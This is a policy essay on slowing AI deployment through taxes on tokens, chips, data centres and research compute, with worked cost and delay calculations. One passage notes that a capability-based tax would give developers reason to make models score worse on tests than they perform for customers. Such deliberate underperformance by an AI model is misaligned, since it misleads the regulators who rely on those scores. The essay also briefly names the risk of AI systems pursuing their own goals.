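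*Dodging Robin Hood* (Coelho 2014) concludes that moving trades abroad was no longer a major way to avoid the tax in either country. Investors instead changed the timing of their trades or used other instruments, such as contracts for differences, which pay out the change in a share's price without the investor buying the share. The French tax raised between €697 million and €964 million a year from 2013 to 2017, against an initial forecast of €1.5 billion.

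### A base that cannot move

Campbell and Froot conclude that a tax on trading fails when it falls on something with a close, untaxed substitute. Traders could use a London broker instead of a Stockholm one, or a forward instead of a future. But nothing else is quite the same as owning a share in Volvo, and the law of a company's home country determines who owns its shares. Britain, France and Italy tied their taxes to the company, which rarely moves, rather than to where the trade takes place.

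This kept the tax base in place but left out much of the fastest trading. France and Italy tax only the shares an investor has gained by the end of the day, so someone who buys in the morning and sells in the afternoon pays nothing. Both also exempt market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell all day. These exemptions help markets run smoothly, but they leave untaxed the quick round trips that Tobin most wanted to discourage. A government looking for a tax base that can't move may end up taxing something other than the activity it wants to slow.

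The comparison with AI is weakest on ownership. A share is worth little to a buyer whose ownership the law doesn't recognise, but an AI model's answer is useful without any official stamp, even if it comes from a computer in an untaxed country.

Traders also work with very thin margins. A bank that expects to earn 0.02% on a bond trade will drop the trade or find a way around the tax if the tax is 0.03%. A company that halves the cost of a task by using AI would still save money after paying a tax of a few per cent. AI customers may therefore put less effort into avoiding a small tax than Swedish bond traders did, but the tax will also do less to slow their adoption of AI.

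Share traders also need people to trade with, so they go where others already trade. This probably helped keep some trading in Stockholm for years, and may have kept some in London after the tax ended. An AI customer can switch to a foreign supplier even if no one else does. However, an Ericsson share was the same whether bought in London or Stockholm, while a foreign AI model may be worse, or the customer's data may have to stay in the country.

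## Taxes on tokens and other AI use

AI companies already meter most of what they sell to businesses, so a tax on AI use wouldn't need a new unit of measurement, as a robot tax would. The unit is the token, which in English text is often a short word or part of a longer one. OpenAI charges one rate for the tokens a customer sends, a much lower rate for text the model has already processed and stored ("cached" input), and a higher rate for the tokens the model writes. A token tax would be added to these charges.

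Several prominent Americans proposed or backed such taxes in 2026, mostly to fund help for displaced workers. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Bill Gates now wants to tax tokens as well as robots. Amodei has suggested a 3% levy on revenue from model use. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, proposed a 10% surcharge on token charges. *The Case for an AI Token Tax* (The AI Daily Brief, 2026) describes this as roughly what employers already pay in payroll taxes.

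A tax on AI use set at the payroll tax rate would raise much less than the payroll tax, because AI costs so much less than a salary. An American employer pays $3,825 in payroll tax on a $50,000 salary. If a model does the same work for $1,000 of tokens, even a 10% tax collects only $100. The government would need a rate of about 380% to collect $3,825.

### Casar's bill

The most developed proposal is the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which Representative Casar introduced with two other Democrats on 6 August 2026. The House referred the bill to two committees (U.S. Congress, 2026), and it has not come to a vote.

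The bill would tax companies that develop, modify or sell access to large foundation models, which are general-purpose models that others can adapt to many tasks. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a company would pay the larger of two amounts each year, either 2% of the market value of the tokens its models process or 3% of its income from AI services, including certain deals with related companies. Some research and nonprofit uses would be exempt, and the tax would start a year after the bill became law.

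A company that processed tokens worth $100 million and sold them all at that price would owe $3 million, because 3% of its sales is more than 2% of the tokens' value. The 2% calculation would matter only if the tokens were worth more than one and a half times the company's sales, perhaps because the company answered many people for free. In a New York Times interview, part of which appears in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*, Casar said he included both measures so that companies couldn't escape the tax by redefining the token. His May op-ed, *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026), had proposed computing power as the second measure, and a higher rate on AI used by big corporations than on AI used by individuals.

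The so-called token tax is a percentage of the price, so it shrinks as prices fall. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model at $40 per million output tokens, down from $50 for the previous version. If customers bore the whole 3% tax, they would pay $41.20. The $10 price cut was more than eight times as large as the $1.20 tax.

The rates of 2% and 3% apply while unemployment is 5% or less and rise when it is higher. The bill measures unemployment with U-4, which counts people who have given up looking for work as well as the officially unemployed. The higher rates would slow AI deployment more as jobs disappeared, but only after layoffs had begun. Unemployment also rises in ordinary recessions, when AI may have caused few of the job losses.

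The revenue would fund a Work Protection Administration, which would give grants to states, cities, schools and nonprofits to hire people for work such as building housing and caring for children.

Rep. Greg Casar wants AI companies, not their customers, to pay the tax. But his office's press release, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), also promises that the tax will save jobs by offsetting the tax break employers get when they automate. These aims conflict, because the tax gives employers less reason to automate only if it raises the price they pay for AI.

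### Fifty cents per million tokens

In May 2026, the investor Mark Cuban proposed a federal tax on commercial AI providers of less than 50 cents per million tokens. The tax would exempt open-source models and models that people run on their own devices. Digital Today reports that he expected it to raise about $10 billion a year at first. Raising that much at the full 50 cents would require taxing 20 quadrillion tokens a year.

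Cuban's main aim was to save electricity, not to slow AI. He argued that a charge on each token would push companies to use fewer of them. Palmer Luckey, founder of the defence company Anduril, replied that companies already have enough reason to be efficient.

A flat charge per token raises the price of cheap models by the largest percentage. A charge of 50 cents per million tokens adds 2% to a price of $25 and 125% to a price of 40 cents. The table shows the effect of this charge on list prices from autumn 2026. The prices for GPT-6 Luna come from Yotta Labs' *GPT-6 Astra Price* (2026), and the others come from the developers.

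| Model | Input price per million tokens | 50 cents as a share | Output price per million tokens | 50 cents as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | 5% | $50.00 | 1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | 6% | $40.00 | 1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2.00 | 25% | $10.00 | 5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | 500% | $0.50 | 100% |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes Astra as the company's most capable model. Luna is the cheapest of the three GPT-6 models. Astra's output costs 100 times as much as Luna's before the tax and about 50 times as much after it. The tax would therefore give customers a reason to switch from weaker models to stronger ones, which is the opposite of what someone worried about dangerous capabilities would want.

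A tax on cheap models might still slow job losses, since companies are likely to use them for large volumes of routine work. But even a tax that doubles the price may not make much difference. Suppose a customer-service conversation takes 5,000 tokens. At Luna's output price, those tokens cost a quarter of a cent without the tax and half a cent with it. If an employee costs $3 per conversation, the company will automate either way.

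A tax rate that sounds small can also be very high. Mallory McMorrow, a Michigan state senator who was running for the US Senate, proposed a "modest fee" on companies' AI use. CPA Practice Advisor's *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes* reports that the fee would fund apprenticeships. The AI Daily Brief gives the rate as a fraction of a cent per token. A hundredth of a cent per token, for example, is $100 per million tokens, twice the price of Astra's output. Cuban's rate of 50 cents per million tokens is one twenty-thousandth of a cent per token.

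### What counts as a token

A per-unit tax requires a legal definition of the unit, but each developer decides how to divide text into tokens. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the think tank American Action Forum, raised this problem in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). Casar's bill defines tokens as discrete units of data, according to Leddy in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. This definition is broad enough to cover any developer's method, but it doesn't make token counts comparable between developers.

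Software called a tokeniser divides text into tokens. If one company's tokeniser splits a contract into 10,000 tokens and a competitor's splits it into 8,000, the competitor owes 20% less tax for processing it. A company could also lower its tax by redesigning its tokeniser to produce longer tokens, even if its customers used AI as much as before.

Language makes the differences larger. In a reply to Cuban summarised by The AI Daily Brief, David Friedman points out that Mandarin takes two to three times as many tokens as English, and some less widely used languages take 10 to 15 times as many. The tax on documents that come to a million tokens in English would be 50 cents. For the same documents, the tax would be $1 to $1.50 in Mandarin and up to $7.50 in the less widely used languages.

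Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and customers usually don't see these reasoning tokens. A 100-word answer may follow thousands of words of hidden reasoning. A tax on visible tokens alone would miss much of the use and encourage companies to hide more tokens. To tax all tokens, the tax office would need a way to count reasoning tokens that it can't see.

The effect of a token tax on AI agents also depends on whether it covers cached input, because agents reread the same files and instructions many times during a long task. Suppose an agent running on Claude Fable 5.2 reads 1 million new tokens, rereads 10 million cached ones at 20 cents per million and writes 200,000. The task costs $18. A tax of 50 cents per million on every token would add $5.60, or 31%. If the tax excluded cached tokens, it would add 60 cents, or 3%. Cuban named caching among the savings he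 hoped to encourage, but the tax would encourage it only if cached tokens were exempt or taxed at a lower rate.

The number of tokens needed for a task can also change. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to finish work in fewer tokens, even without a tax to encourage it. If a task that took a million tokens now takes half a million, the flat tax on it halves. A percentage tax avoids most of these problems because it applies to what customers pay, however the company counts tokens.

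### Checking the count

*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a percentage tax on the price of tokens and a way to check what companies report. At a 10% rate, an AI company would pay the government 10 cents when a customer's tokens cost $1. The tax would apply only to companies above a certain revenue, and the money would go to the country where the customer is, not the one where the computers are.

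Most of the checking would fall to the compute provider, the cloud company whose data centres run the model. It would go through up to three stages:

1. The provider keeps its own log of how many tokens the model processes, and the tax office compares this log with the AI company's figures. Cloud companies already record how much computing each customer uses and whether it is for training or inference.
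2. If the logs can't confirm the count, the company pays a standard amount for each request. An independent commission would set this amount from the average use of each type of model, with separate rates for different languages. Irwin and colleagues take the idea from Norway, which has used official norms to limit tax evasion.
3. If the standard amount doesn't work either, outside auditors inspect the process by which the model generates its answers. This is the most reliable check, but companies would resist it because it exposes trade secrets.

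Irwin and colleagues concede that nobody has yet solved the technical problems of the first two stages, so for now a government would have to rely on the third. A company could cheat by choosing among several valid ways of splitting the same text into tokens, secretly running a cheaper model than the one it reported, or understating its hidden reasoning. The paper suggests research on watermarks for verifying token counts, on estimating hidden reasoning from questions and answers, and on sealed areas of a chip that can produce proof of the work they have done.

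Even if the system worked as planned, the standard amount could make the tax too low. If the standard amount is 2,000 tokens per request and a new model uses 20,000, the company pays a tenth of what it should. The commission would have to update the standard amounts about as often as companies release models. The first stage is also weaker when the AI company owns the data centre, as Google does. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same rules to the combined company, which would be checking itself.

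When customers pay by the token, the government can do a simpler check by comparing the number of tokens a company reports with the number on its invoices. Tokens are hardest to count for flat monthly subscriptions, but a percentage tax on the subscription fee doesn't require a count.

### Households pay and businesses don't

Irwin and colleagues would exempt AI that businesses use to make other things. They take this rule from Korinek and Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), which examines how governments can raise money if AI reduces wages and therefore wage tax revenue. Korinek and Lockwood favour taxing consumption and accept a token tax as one way to do so.

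Their exemption follows from the production efficiency theorem, which counts against taxing the tokens that businesses use as inputs, just as it counts against taxing robots. Such a tax can also build up along a chain of businesses. Suppose every sale carries a 10% tax. A software company pays $10 in tax on $100 of tokens and includes it in the price of its program. An accountant who buys the program then pays 10% on a price that already includes the first tax, and the accountant's clients pay 10% on a price that includes both. A value-added tax avoids this by refunding the tax businesses pay on their inputs, so only the final customer bears it.

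*The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) gives the examples of consumer chatbots, which would be taxed, and AI in manufacturing and research, which would not. A family that used a chatbot for homework help would pay the tax, while a bank that replaced its call centre with the same model would not. The tax would therefore exempt most of the AI use that matters for slowing job losses.

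Korinek and Lockwood would also allow taxes on automated services that consumers buy directly, such as robot delivery. If human delivery were taxed less, some customers would choose it, which would slow this kind of automation a little. The tax wouldn't apply to automated bookkeeping, programming or other work inside a company.

The paper deals with raising revenue and, according to a footnote, sets aside the use of taxes to steer behaviour. It later describes Korinek's work with Stiglitz on favouring technology that helps workers, and notes that that work's conclusions about robot taxes also apply to taxes on tokens. Casar, however, wants to change what employers do. Exempting businesses would defeat that purpose, and his bill has no general exemption for them.

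### How much time a tax buys

The earlier examples assumed that the price of AI halves every year. A short calculation, not taken from any of the proposals, gives the delay for other rates of decline.

Suppose the untaxed price of a given capability is P today and falls by a factor g each year. A firm adopts it when the price drops to v, the amount the capability is worth to the firm. Without a tax, the firm waits

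ln(P/v) / ln(g) years

where ln is the natural logarithm. A percentage tax τ (1 for a tax of 100%) multiplies every price by 1 + τ, so the firm has to wait until P(1 + τ) has fallen to v. The difference between the two waits is the delay:

ln(1 + τ) / ln(g) years

The delay does not depend on the value v, so the tax delays firms with a lot to gain just as long as firms with little to gain. The table shows the delay at Casar's 3%, at Weinberg's 10% and at 100%.

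| Yearly fall in price | Delay at 3% | Delay at 10% | Delay at 100% | Tax needed for a two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To a half | 16 days | 50 days | 1 year | 300% |
| To a third | 10 days | 32 days | 7.6 months | 800% |
| To a tenth | 5 days | 15 days | 3.6 months | 9,900% |
| To 1/200 | 2 days | 7 days | 1.6 months | About 4,000,000% |

Mowshowitz reached a similar conclusion without algebra in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*. He wrote that the tax gains "a small amount of time" at best unless it makes up most of what customers pay.

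The last row uses Friedman's estimate that token prices fell about 200-fold a year for two years in a row. List prices have fallen much more slowly. GPT-6 Sol costs half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model it replaced, and Claude Fable 5.2 costs 20% less than Fable 5.1. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 at less than half the price of Claude Mythos Preview, which it had introduced two months earlier. A price that halved every two months would fall 64-fold in a year, but one launch is weak evidence of a trend.

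These figures measure different things. The price can fall 200-fold for a customer who needs only what a good model could do two years ago, because a much smaller and cheaper model can now do it. A customer who always wants the best model has seen much smaller reductions, and The AI Daily Brief described token prices as rising in May 2026. For that customer, the work gets better while the price stays about the same. The formula still applies if g stands for the yearly rise in the work's value. If that value triples each year at a constant price, a 100% tax again causes a delay of 7.6 months.

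The calculation also assumes that sellers pass on the whole tax. If they pass on half of a 100% tax and prices fall tenfold a year, the delay drops from 3.6 months to 2.1. Two further assumptions are that nobody switches to an untaxed model and, as in the earlier examples, that price alone determines adoption. These assumptions mostly overstate the tax's effect. Other effects could lengthen the delay. Lower sales could leave AI companies with less to spend on research, so prices might fall more slowly. Firms might also postpone adopting AI if they knew the tax would soon end.

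It is harder to say how far use would fall. Irwin and colleagues say economists still need to study how much of a token tax would be passed on in prices, and how elastic demand is for services that AI has taken over, such as customer support. Demand for a particular model is probably elastic, since customers can switch to a similar one, but demand for AI in place of an employee is probably much less elastic as long as the employee costs hundreds of times more.

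As in the earlier examples, elasticity doesn't change the delay. When elasticity is higher, a tax cuts use more, but use also recovers faster as prices fall. If prices fall tenfold in a year, use grows 100-fold with an elasticity of 2 and about threefold with an elasticity of 0.5.

### Shifting the curve or flattening it

A constant percentage tax delays AI adoption without slowing its pace. If prices fall tenfold a year, a 100% tax delays the level of adoption expected in January 2028 until mid-April 2028, and the level expected in January 2029 until mid-April 2029. Workers still face as much change in the year between those April dates as they would have faced from January to January without the tax.

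Felipe Calero's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* treats this difference as crucial. Calero argues that time is most valuable in what he calls a critical window, when people can see a problem clearly enough to prepare for it but the worst has not yet happened. For unemployment, this might be the period when AI has just begun to displace workers and voters are paying attention. Moving the whole curve later delays the window without lengthening it. A useful slowdown has to stretch the curve while society is in the window.

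A percentage tax has to keep rising to stretch adoption over a longer period. Suppose untaxed prices fall tenfold a year and a government wants adoption to take twice as long. The tax would have to reach 216% after one year, 900% after two and about 3,060% after three. If the government repealed it after three years, the price to customers would immediately fall by about 97%.

A fixed per-unit tax becomes a larger share of the price as prices fall. If GPT-6 Sol's output price fell tenfold a year from $10, a tax of 50 cents would be 5% of the price now, 50% after one year and 500% after two. Friedman objects that a fixed charge becomes confiscatory as prices fall, and that lowering it in step with prices would make the revenue collapse. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, answered Cuban with "Imagine a bit tax in 1995". A charge per bit that seemed small for the text-based internet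 of 1995 would have made streaming video prohibitively expensive.

A charge that grows relative to the price helps with pacing, but it affects uses very unevenly. If prices fall tenfold a year, a tax of 50 cents per million tokens delays a use worth $5 per million tokens by 17 days, one worth $1 by 3.6 months, and one worth 60 cents by about 9 months. A use worth 50 cents or less is not worthwhile while the tax lasts. The tax would hardly delay the most valuable uses, which may include most of the work people are now paid to do.

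### A tax that rises with capability

Calero proposes a tax on deployment whose rate rises with the model's capability. He suspects that weaker models mostly help workers, while stronger ones are more likely to replace them. A flat token tax discourages both uses. Under Calero's approach, a government might charge nothing on GPT-6 Luna, 20% on Sol and 100% on Astra. A million tokens of output would then cost 50 cents on Luna, $12 on Sol and $100 on Astra. Cuban's tax would double Luna's price but add only 1% to Astra's.

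Calero isn't certain that stronger models replace more workers, since automation can also create new tasks. He would therefore base the tax's design on evidence from the labour market. If job losses rise with model capability, the tax rate should too. If they rise with total AI use, a flat rate is better. If no jobs disappear even when models are very capable, he sees no need for the tax.

To levy the tax, a government would have to rank models by capability, which Calero admits is difficult. The amount of computing a model uses to answer a question is an unreliable measure, because a small, efficient model can match a larger one from the year before, and a model can use a lot of computing on a hard question without being especially capable. Price is also unreliable. GPT-6 Sol is newer than GPT-5.6 Sol but costs half as much, so a tax based on price would treat it as the weaker model.

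Standard tests measure capability more directly. But if a high score meant a higher tax, developers would have a reason to make their models do worse on the test than they do for customers. A single score would also hide large differences between occupations, because a model could be excellent at programming and poor at handling insurance claims.

The government would also have to decide whether to rate models on a fixed scale or relative to the best one available. On a fixed scale, more of the market would move into the highest band as models improved. The average tax rate would then rise without new legislation, which is what flattening the curve requires. On a relative scale, a model would drop to a lower band once better ones appeared. The tax would then mainly delay the first firms to adopt each new capability.

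Open-weight models also limit how high the tax can be, as Calero recognises, because firms will run these models themselves if commercial ones are taxed too heavily. He is more confident in his proposal to restrict the compute that companies use for research.

### Objections to taxing AI use

Gordon and Patel object that a token tax falls on productive and wasteful uses alike, and that it raises the cost of everything businesses make with AI. A hospital that uses a model to write up patients' notes pays the same rate as a firm that uses one to replace its typists. As with a uniform price on compute, the objection matters less if the aim is to slow AI everywhere. It is stronger against a tax meant only to prevent layoffs, and it is why Calero's design is more selective.

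The AI Daily Brief argues that a flat token tax would discourage experiments. It reports that companies already limit AI to uses with a clear return, and a tax would make them more cautious about looking for new uses. Large companies could negotiate discounts or run their own models, while small ones would pay in full. Irwin and colleagues answer similar concerns with exemptions for small firms. But their exemption depends on the size of the seller, as does Casar's bill, which focuses on large AI companies, so a small business that buys from Anthropic or OpenAI would still pay the higher price.

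The Tax Foundation, a think tank, calls designing policies to slow adoption "foolish". It cites research linking Europe's slower growth since 2000 to lower investment in new technology, and it attributes part of Japan's long stagnation to slow adoption of software. But these economies fell behind over decades, while a 3% or 10% tax on AI would delay adoption by days or weeks. A delay that short wouldn't do the same kind of damage, though it also wouldn't give workers much time to adjust. The comparison is more relevant to a permanent per-unit tax, which could keep some uses off the market for as long as it lasted.

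The Tax Foundation would rather improve unemployment insurance and retraining. Casar supports retraining too, but compares relying on it during mass unemployment to giving swimming lessons on the Titanic. Retraining doesn't slow layoffs, though it could help workers make better use of whatever time they have.

Irwin and colleagues discuss a related objection based on Jevons' paradox, the nineteenth-century observation that more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal. If cheaper AI leads to much wider use, a tax that keeps prices up will hold back the benefits. They suggest waiting until AI is producing transformative growth before starting the tax. This makes sense for raising revenue, but a tax meant to slow deployment would then start after much of the change had happened.

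Luckey's other objection to Cuban's plan was that the government would build a system to track all AI use and punish people who didn't report theirs. A percentage tax on sales requires little more than the totals companies already keep. The audit scheme would require cloud providers to log token counts as well, although Irwin and colleagues want the providers to protect users' privacy. Calero's tax would also require records of which model handled each request.

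## Taxes on chips, data centres and research compute

A company needs chips, a data centre, electricity and a trained model to sell tokens, and a government could tax any of these. A tax on chips or data centres raises the cost of both research and serving customers, while a tax on research compute slows the development of new models without making existing ones more expensive. The United States already taxes some AI chips, but to encourage domestic production rather than to slow AI.

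### The American chip tariff

On 14 January 2026, President Trump announced a 25% tariff on certain advanced computing chips and some products that contain them. He used Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. The proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), attributes the threat to dependence on foreign suppliers, since the United States fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs. Its stated goals include more domestic production and faster AI innovation.

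The exemptions follow from those goals. Importers owe no tariff on chips for American data centres, research, startups, repairs, public agencies, or most consumer and industrial products. *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that the tariff applied to almost none of the $143.2 billion of computer processing units imported in the first half of 2026. The tariff therefore provides no evidence about how AI companies respond to higher chip prices.

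That could change. The Commerce Department owed the president a review of the data-centre market by 1 July but had not published one by late August, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026). *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* (Law360) reported that the commerce secretary wants a broad chip tariff with exemptions for companies that commit to manufacturing in America. In December, the administration threatened the Korean memory makers Samsung and SK hynix with higher tariffs to get them to manufacture there too, according to *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* (Lee, 2026). Such a tariff might slow AI for a few years, but if it worked as intended, the new factories would add to the world's chip supply.

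### A charge on chips bound for China

The tariff does apply to one group of AI buyers, Chinese customers for Nvidia's H200 chip. In December 2025, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, its second-best AI chip, to China in exchange for a payment to the government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The Constitution forbids tariffs on exports, as the same agency's *Congressional and Presidential Authority to Impose Import Tariffs* notes, so the government collects the money when the chips enter the United States, before they go on to China.

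Nvidia's supplier makes the H200 in Taiwan. Before Nvidia can export the chips to China, an independent laboratory in the United States has to test samples from each application, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. The chips therefore pass through the United States and incur the 25% tariff. Exporters can often reclaim import duties on goods they re-export, but the proclamation rules out refunds of this tariff.

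The government also caps shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half of what the maker ships to American customers. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review each licence application individually.

In July, a US official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter that ended on 25 October, before it stopped shipping them. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (The Express Tribune, 2026) says the company gave no reason. Beijing had restricted imports to make Chinese companies less dependent on American technology, and about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting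 its approval.

The price doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle, since so many chips had reached Hong Kong. The charge also came with a loosening of controls that had kept such chips out of China since 2022. Chinese companies could buy more American chips with the charge than under the ban, so the charge is a poor example of a tax that slows AI.

### What a full tariff might do

The best-known estimate of how much a tariff without the data-centre exemption would raise costs comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that wants to keep the exemption. Its *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (2026) calculates that computing equipment makes up 78% of data-centre spending and that the United States imports about 80% of this equipment. A 25% tariff on imported chips and servers would therefore add 15.6% to the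 cost of a data centre (0.78 × 0.80 × 0.25).

CCIA then assumes how much planned building each kind of company would cancel, move abroad or delay beyond 2030:

| Who is building | Share of building | Assumed cut |
|---|---|---|
| Large technology companies that pay from their own income | 60% | 10% |
| Specialist developers that borrow | 30% | 40% |
| Other companies | 10% | 20% |

The total cut is about 20%, or $450 billion over five years. More than half comes from the specialist developers, because the extra cost would use up most of the profit their investors expect. Firms that had trouble borrowing also cut investment most after South Korea's 2017 reform.

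These cuts are assumptions. They imply an elasticity of about 1.5. ITIF's *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* (2026) takes a figure of 1.3 for computing and communications goods from earlier research. Building would fall by 17% if the elasticity were 1.3, and by 7% if it were 0.5. If the computing power under construction doubled every year, a 20% cut would put it about four months behind. The worldwide delay would be shorter, because some of the 20% would be built in other countries.

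Small changes in the rules would weaken the tariff substantially. Most imported AI chips arrive inside servers, and CCIA estimates that exempting servers would reduce the added cost from 15.6% to 4.7%.

### Electricity and sales taxes

Virginia, which has the world's largest data-centre market, adopted a tax on data centres' electricity use in 2026, and some other states are withdrawing sales-tax exemptions they once offered to attract data centres. These taxes look large in a state budget but are small compared with the cost of the chips. I-Connect007 reports an industry estimate that chips account for more than half of the capital cost of an AI data centre.

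Suppose an AI chip, with its share of the server, building and cooling, costs $50,000 and runs non-stop for five years. It draws 1.5 kilowatts, and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Electricity over the five years costs about $5,300, so an hour of computing costs $1.26, of which only 12 cents is for power.

The table adds four possible taxes to this example. The delay is calculated assuming that the cost of a given amount of computing halves every two years and that cost alone determines how much companies buy. The sales tax applies to the computing equipment at 6%, the rate in northern Virginia.

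| Tax | Added cost over five years | Rise in the cost of computing | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | $657 | 1.2% | 12 days |
| 6% sales tax on equipment | $2,340 | 4.2% | 44 days |
| 8 cents per kilowatt-hour | $5,256 | 9.5% | 3.1 months |
| 25% tariff on imported chips and servers | $7,800 | 14.1% | 4.6 months |

An electricity tax would have to reach about 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, one and a half times the price of the power, to add as much to costs as the tariff. Even then, companies would keep running the chips they already owned if an hour of computing was worth more than 30 cents to them. The tax would mainly discourage new construction, and it would fall less heavily on efficient chips.

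A tax on hardware causes a longer delay than a tax on tokens at the same rate, because hardware gets cheaper more slowly than finished AI services do. But companies also learn to do more with the same hardware, which shortens the delay. If the cost of reaching a given capability halves every six months, the tariff delays that capability by only about five weeks.

### Memory prices as a rough test

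The sharp rise in memory chip prices in 2026, when factories couldn't keep up with demand, provides a rough check on how AI companies respond to higher costs. AI servers need a lot of memory. If memory makes up a tenth of a data centre's cost, doubling its price adds 10% to the total, which is in the range of the larger taxes in the table.

Builders don't seem to have cut back. CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (October 2026) estimated that a 25% tariff would put about $900 billion of investment at risk, double its June estimate. The tariff rate was the same, but CCIA used a later five-year period and a larger figure for planned investment. It also found that the United States imported 24% fewer processing units from Mexico in the first eight months of 2026 than a year earlier, while their value more than doubled. Fewer units needn't mean less computing power,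 because one newer machine can do the work of many older ones.

This suggests that CCIA may have overestimated how much a tariff would reduce building, at least by the richest companies. But memory became expensive because AI companies wanted more of it, and a tax would raise the price without that increase in demand. The companies' spending might have grown even faster if memory had stayed cheap.

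A shortage also changes who bears a tax. Suppose factories can make 100 memory chips and buyers will take all of them at $50 each. If every country adds a $10 tax, buyers still pay $50, the factories keep $40, and the same 100 chips reach data centres. The tax cuts the manufacturers' profits but does not slow AI deployment until supply catches up. If only the United States adds the tax, the factories can sell elsewhere for $50, so American buyers have to pay $60 and will probably buy fewer.

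### A rising tax on research compute

All of these taxes fall on a hospital's use of AI as well as on the development of new models. Calero objects to limits on data centres for this reason. Such limits would also hold back specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and poses little danger. For catastrophic risks, Calero would instead restrict R&D compute through three combined measures.

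A hard cap would limit the R&D compute each company can use in a year. Below the cap, a tax would rise with the amount used, starting at a threshold high enough to spare small developers. A separate limit on the compute in any single training run would prevent a company from putting its whole yearly allowance into one model.

A limit on training runs alone would miss most of the compute that developers use for R&D. Calero uses an estimate that only about a tenth goes to the final run that produces a model. The rest goes to experiments, failed runs and producing training data, work through which researchers find methods that make the next model better or cheaper. The estimate comes largely from one company in one year, so the true share could be quite different.

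Calero doesn't propose specific rates, but an invented schedule shows how the tax and the cap would interact. In this example, one unit of R&D compute costs $1 billion before tax.

| Units used in a year | Tax | Cost of each unit with tax |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | None | $1 billion |
| 5 to 8 | 50% | $1.5 billion |
| 9 and 10 | 100% | $2 billion |
| More than 10 | Not allowed | – |

A company that expects to gain $1.6 billion from each further unit stops at eight. If better methods raise that gain to $2.5 billion, it buys two more and pays a total of $4 billion in tax. It would then like to buy more, but the cap prevents it. The tax slows research less as research becomes more valuable. Calero considers this partly an advantage, because some of the delayed progress can be released gradually. The cap is meant for dangers that could arrive too suddenly for gradual release to help.

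Regulators would adjust the cap and the tax as they learned more. Calero would also raise the cap for a company with an approved safety case, a documented argument that it can manage the risks of moving faster. This would reward safety research with more compute, which a plain tax doesn't do.

### Why a short, early slowdown may gain nothing

The timing matters because preparation does the most good in the critical window. For the danger that AI systems pursue their own goals, that window might be the period when models are not yet dangerous but are similar enough to dangerous ones for researchers to learn from them.

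A short slowdown before the window doesn't lengthen it, and may shorten it by creating an overhang. While a government holds back training, chip makers keep improving chips and researchers keep finding better methods. When the restriction ends, companies can use all these improvements at once, and progress is faster for a while than it would have been without the slowdown.

For example, suppose AI capability quadruples every year on some scale. The critical window opens at 64 times today's level and closes at 1,024 times, when the models become dangerous. Without a slowdown, AI enters the window after three years and leaves it after five.

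| Policy | AI enters the window | AI leaves the window | Time in the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | Year 3 | Year 5 | 2 years |
| Six-month pause now, no catching up | Year 3.5 | Year 5.5 | 2 years |
| Six-month pause now, caught up within a year | Year 3 | Year 5 | 2 years |
| Six-month pause just before the window, caught up a year later | Year 3.3 | Year 5 | 1 year 8 months |
| Capability only doubles each year inside the window | Year 3 | Year 7 | 4 years |

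In the fourth row, the companies catch up within the window, so researchers lose four months of their most useful time because of the pause. Only the last policy gives them more of that time, but it also lets a large overhang build up. By year 7, a developer that ignored the restriction could have reached 16 times the permitted level.

Calero expects this to make a long slowdown harder to enforce, because reaching the limit becomes cheaper, so more companies and countries can do it, and because breaking the limit brings a larger reward. Extra time in the window does harm if nobody uses it well, since it also gives thieves longer to steal a powerful model.

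The example probably overstates how completely companies would catch up. Calero acknowledges that a slowdown of several years would reduce demand for chips and so slow their improvement, and that a shortage of compute would limit the overhang. Time gained early is also useful, because a legislature can write a law and a tax office can learn to inspect data centres years before anyone trains a dangerous model. Calero sees a case for introducing a weak version early and tightening it later, though he recognises the argument that governments might misuse the power.

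### Research disguised as customer service

A company that pays tax on research but not on serving customers has a reason to report research as customer service. Calero suggests comparing the compute a company owns with the compute its customers use. If a company owns 100 units, reports 30 as research and can show customer business for only 50, an inspector should ask about the other 20. He would count computing as R&D whenever the company controls it and the results help its research, including services it buys from other developers.

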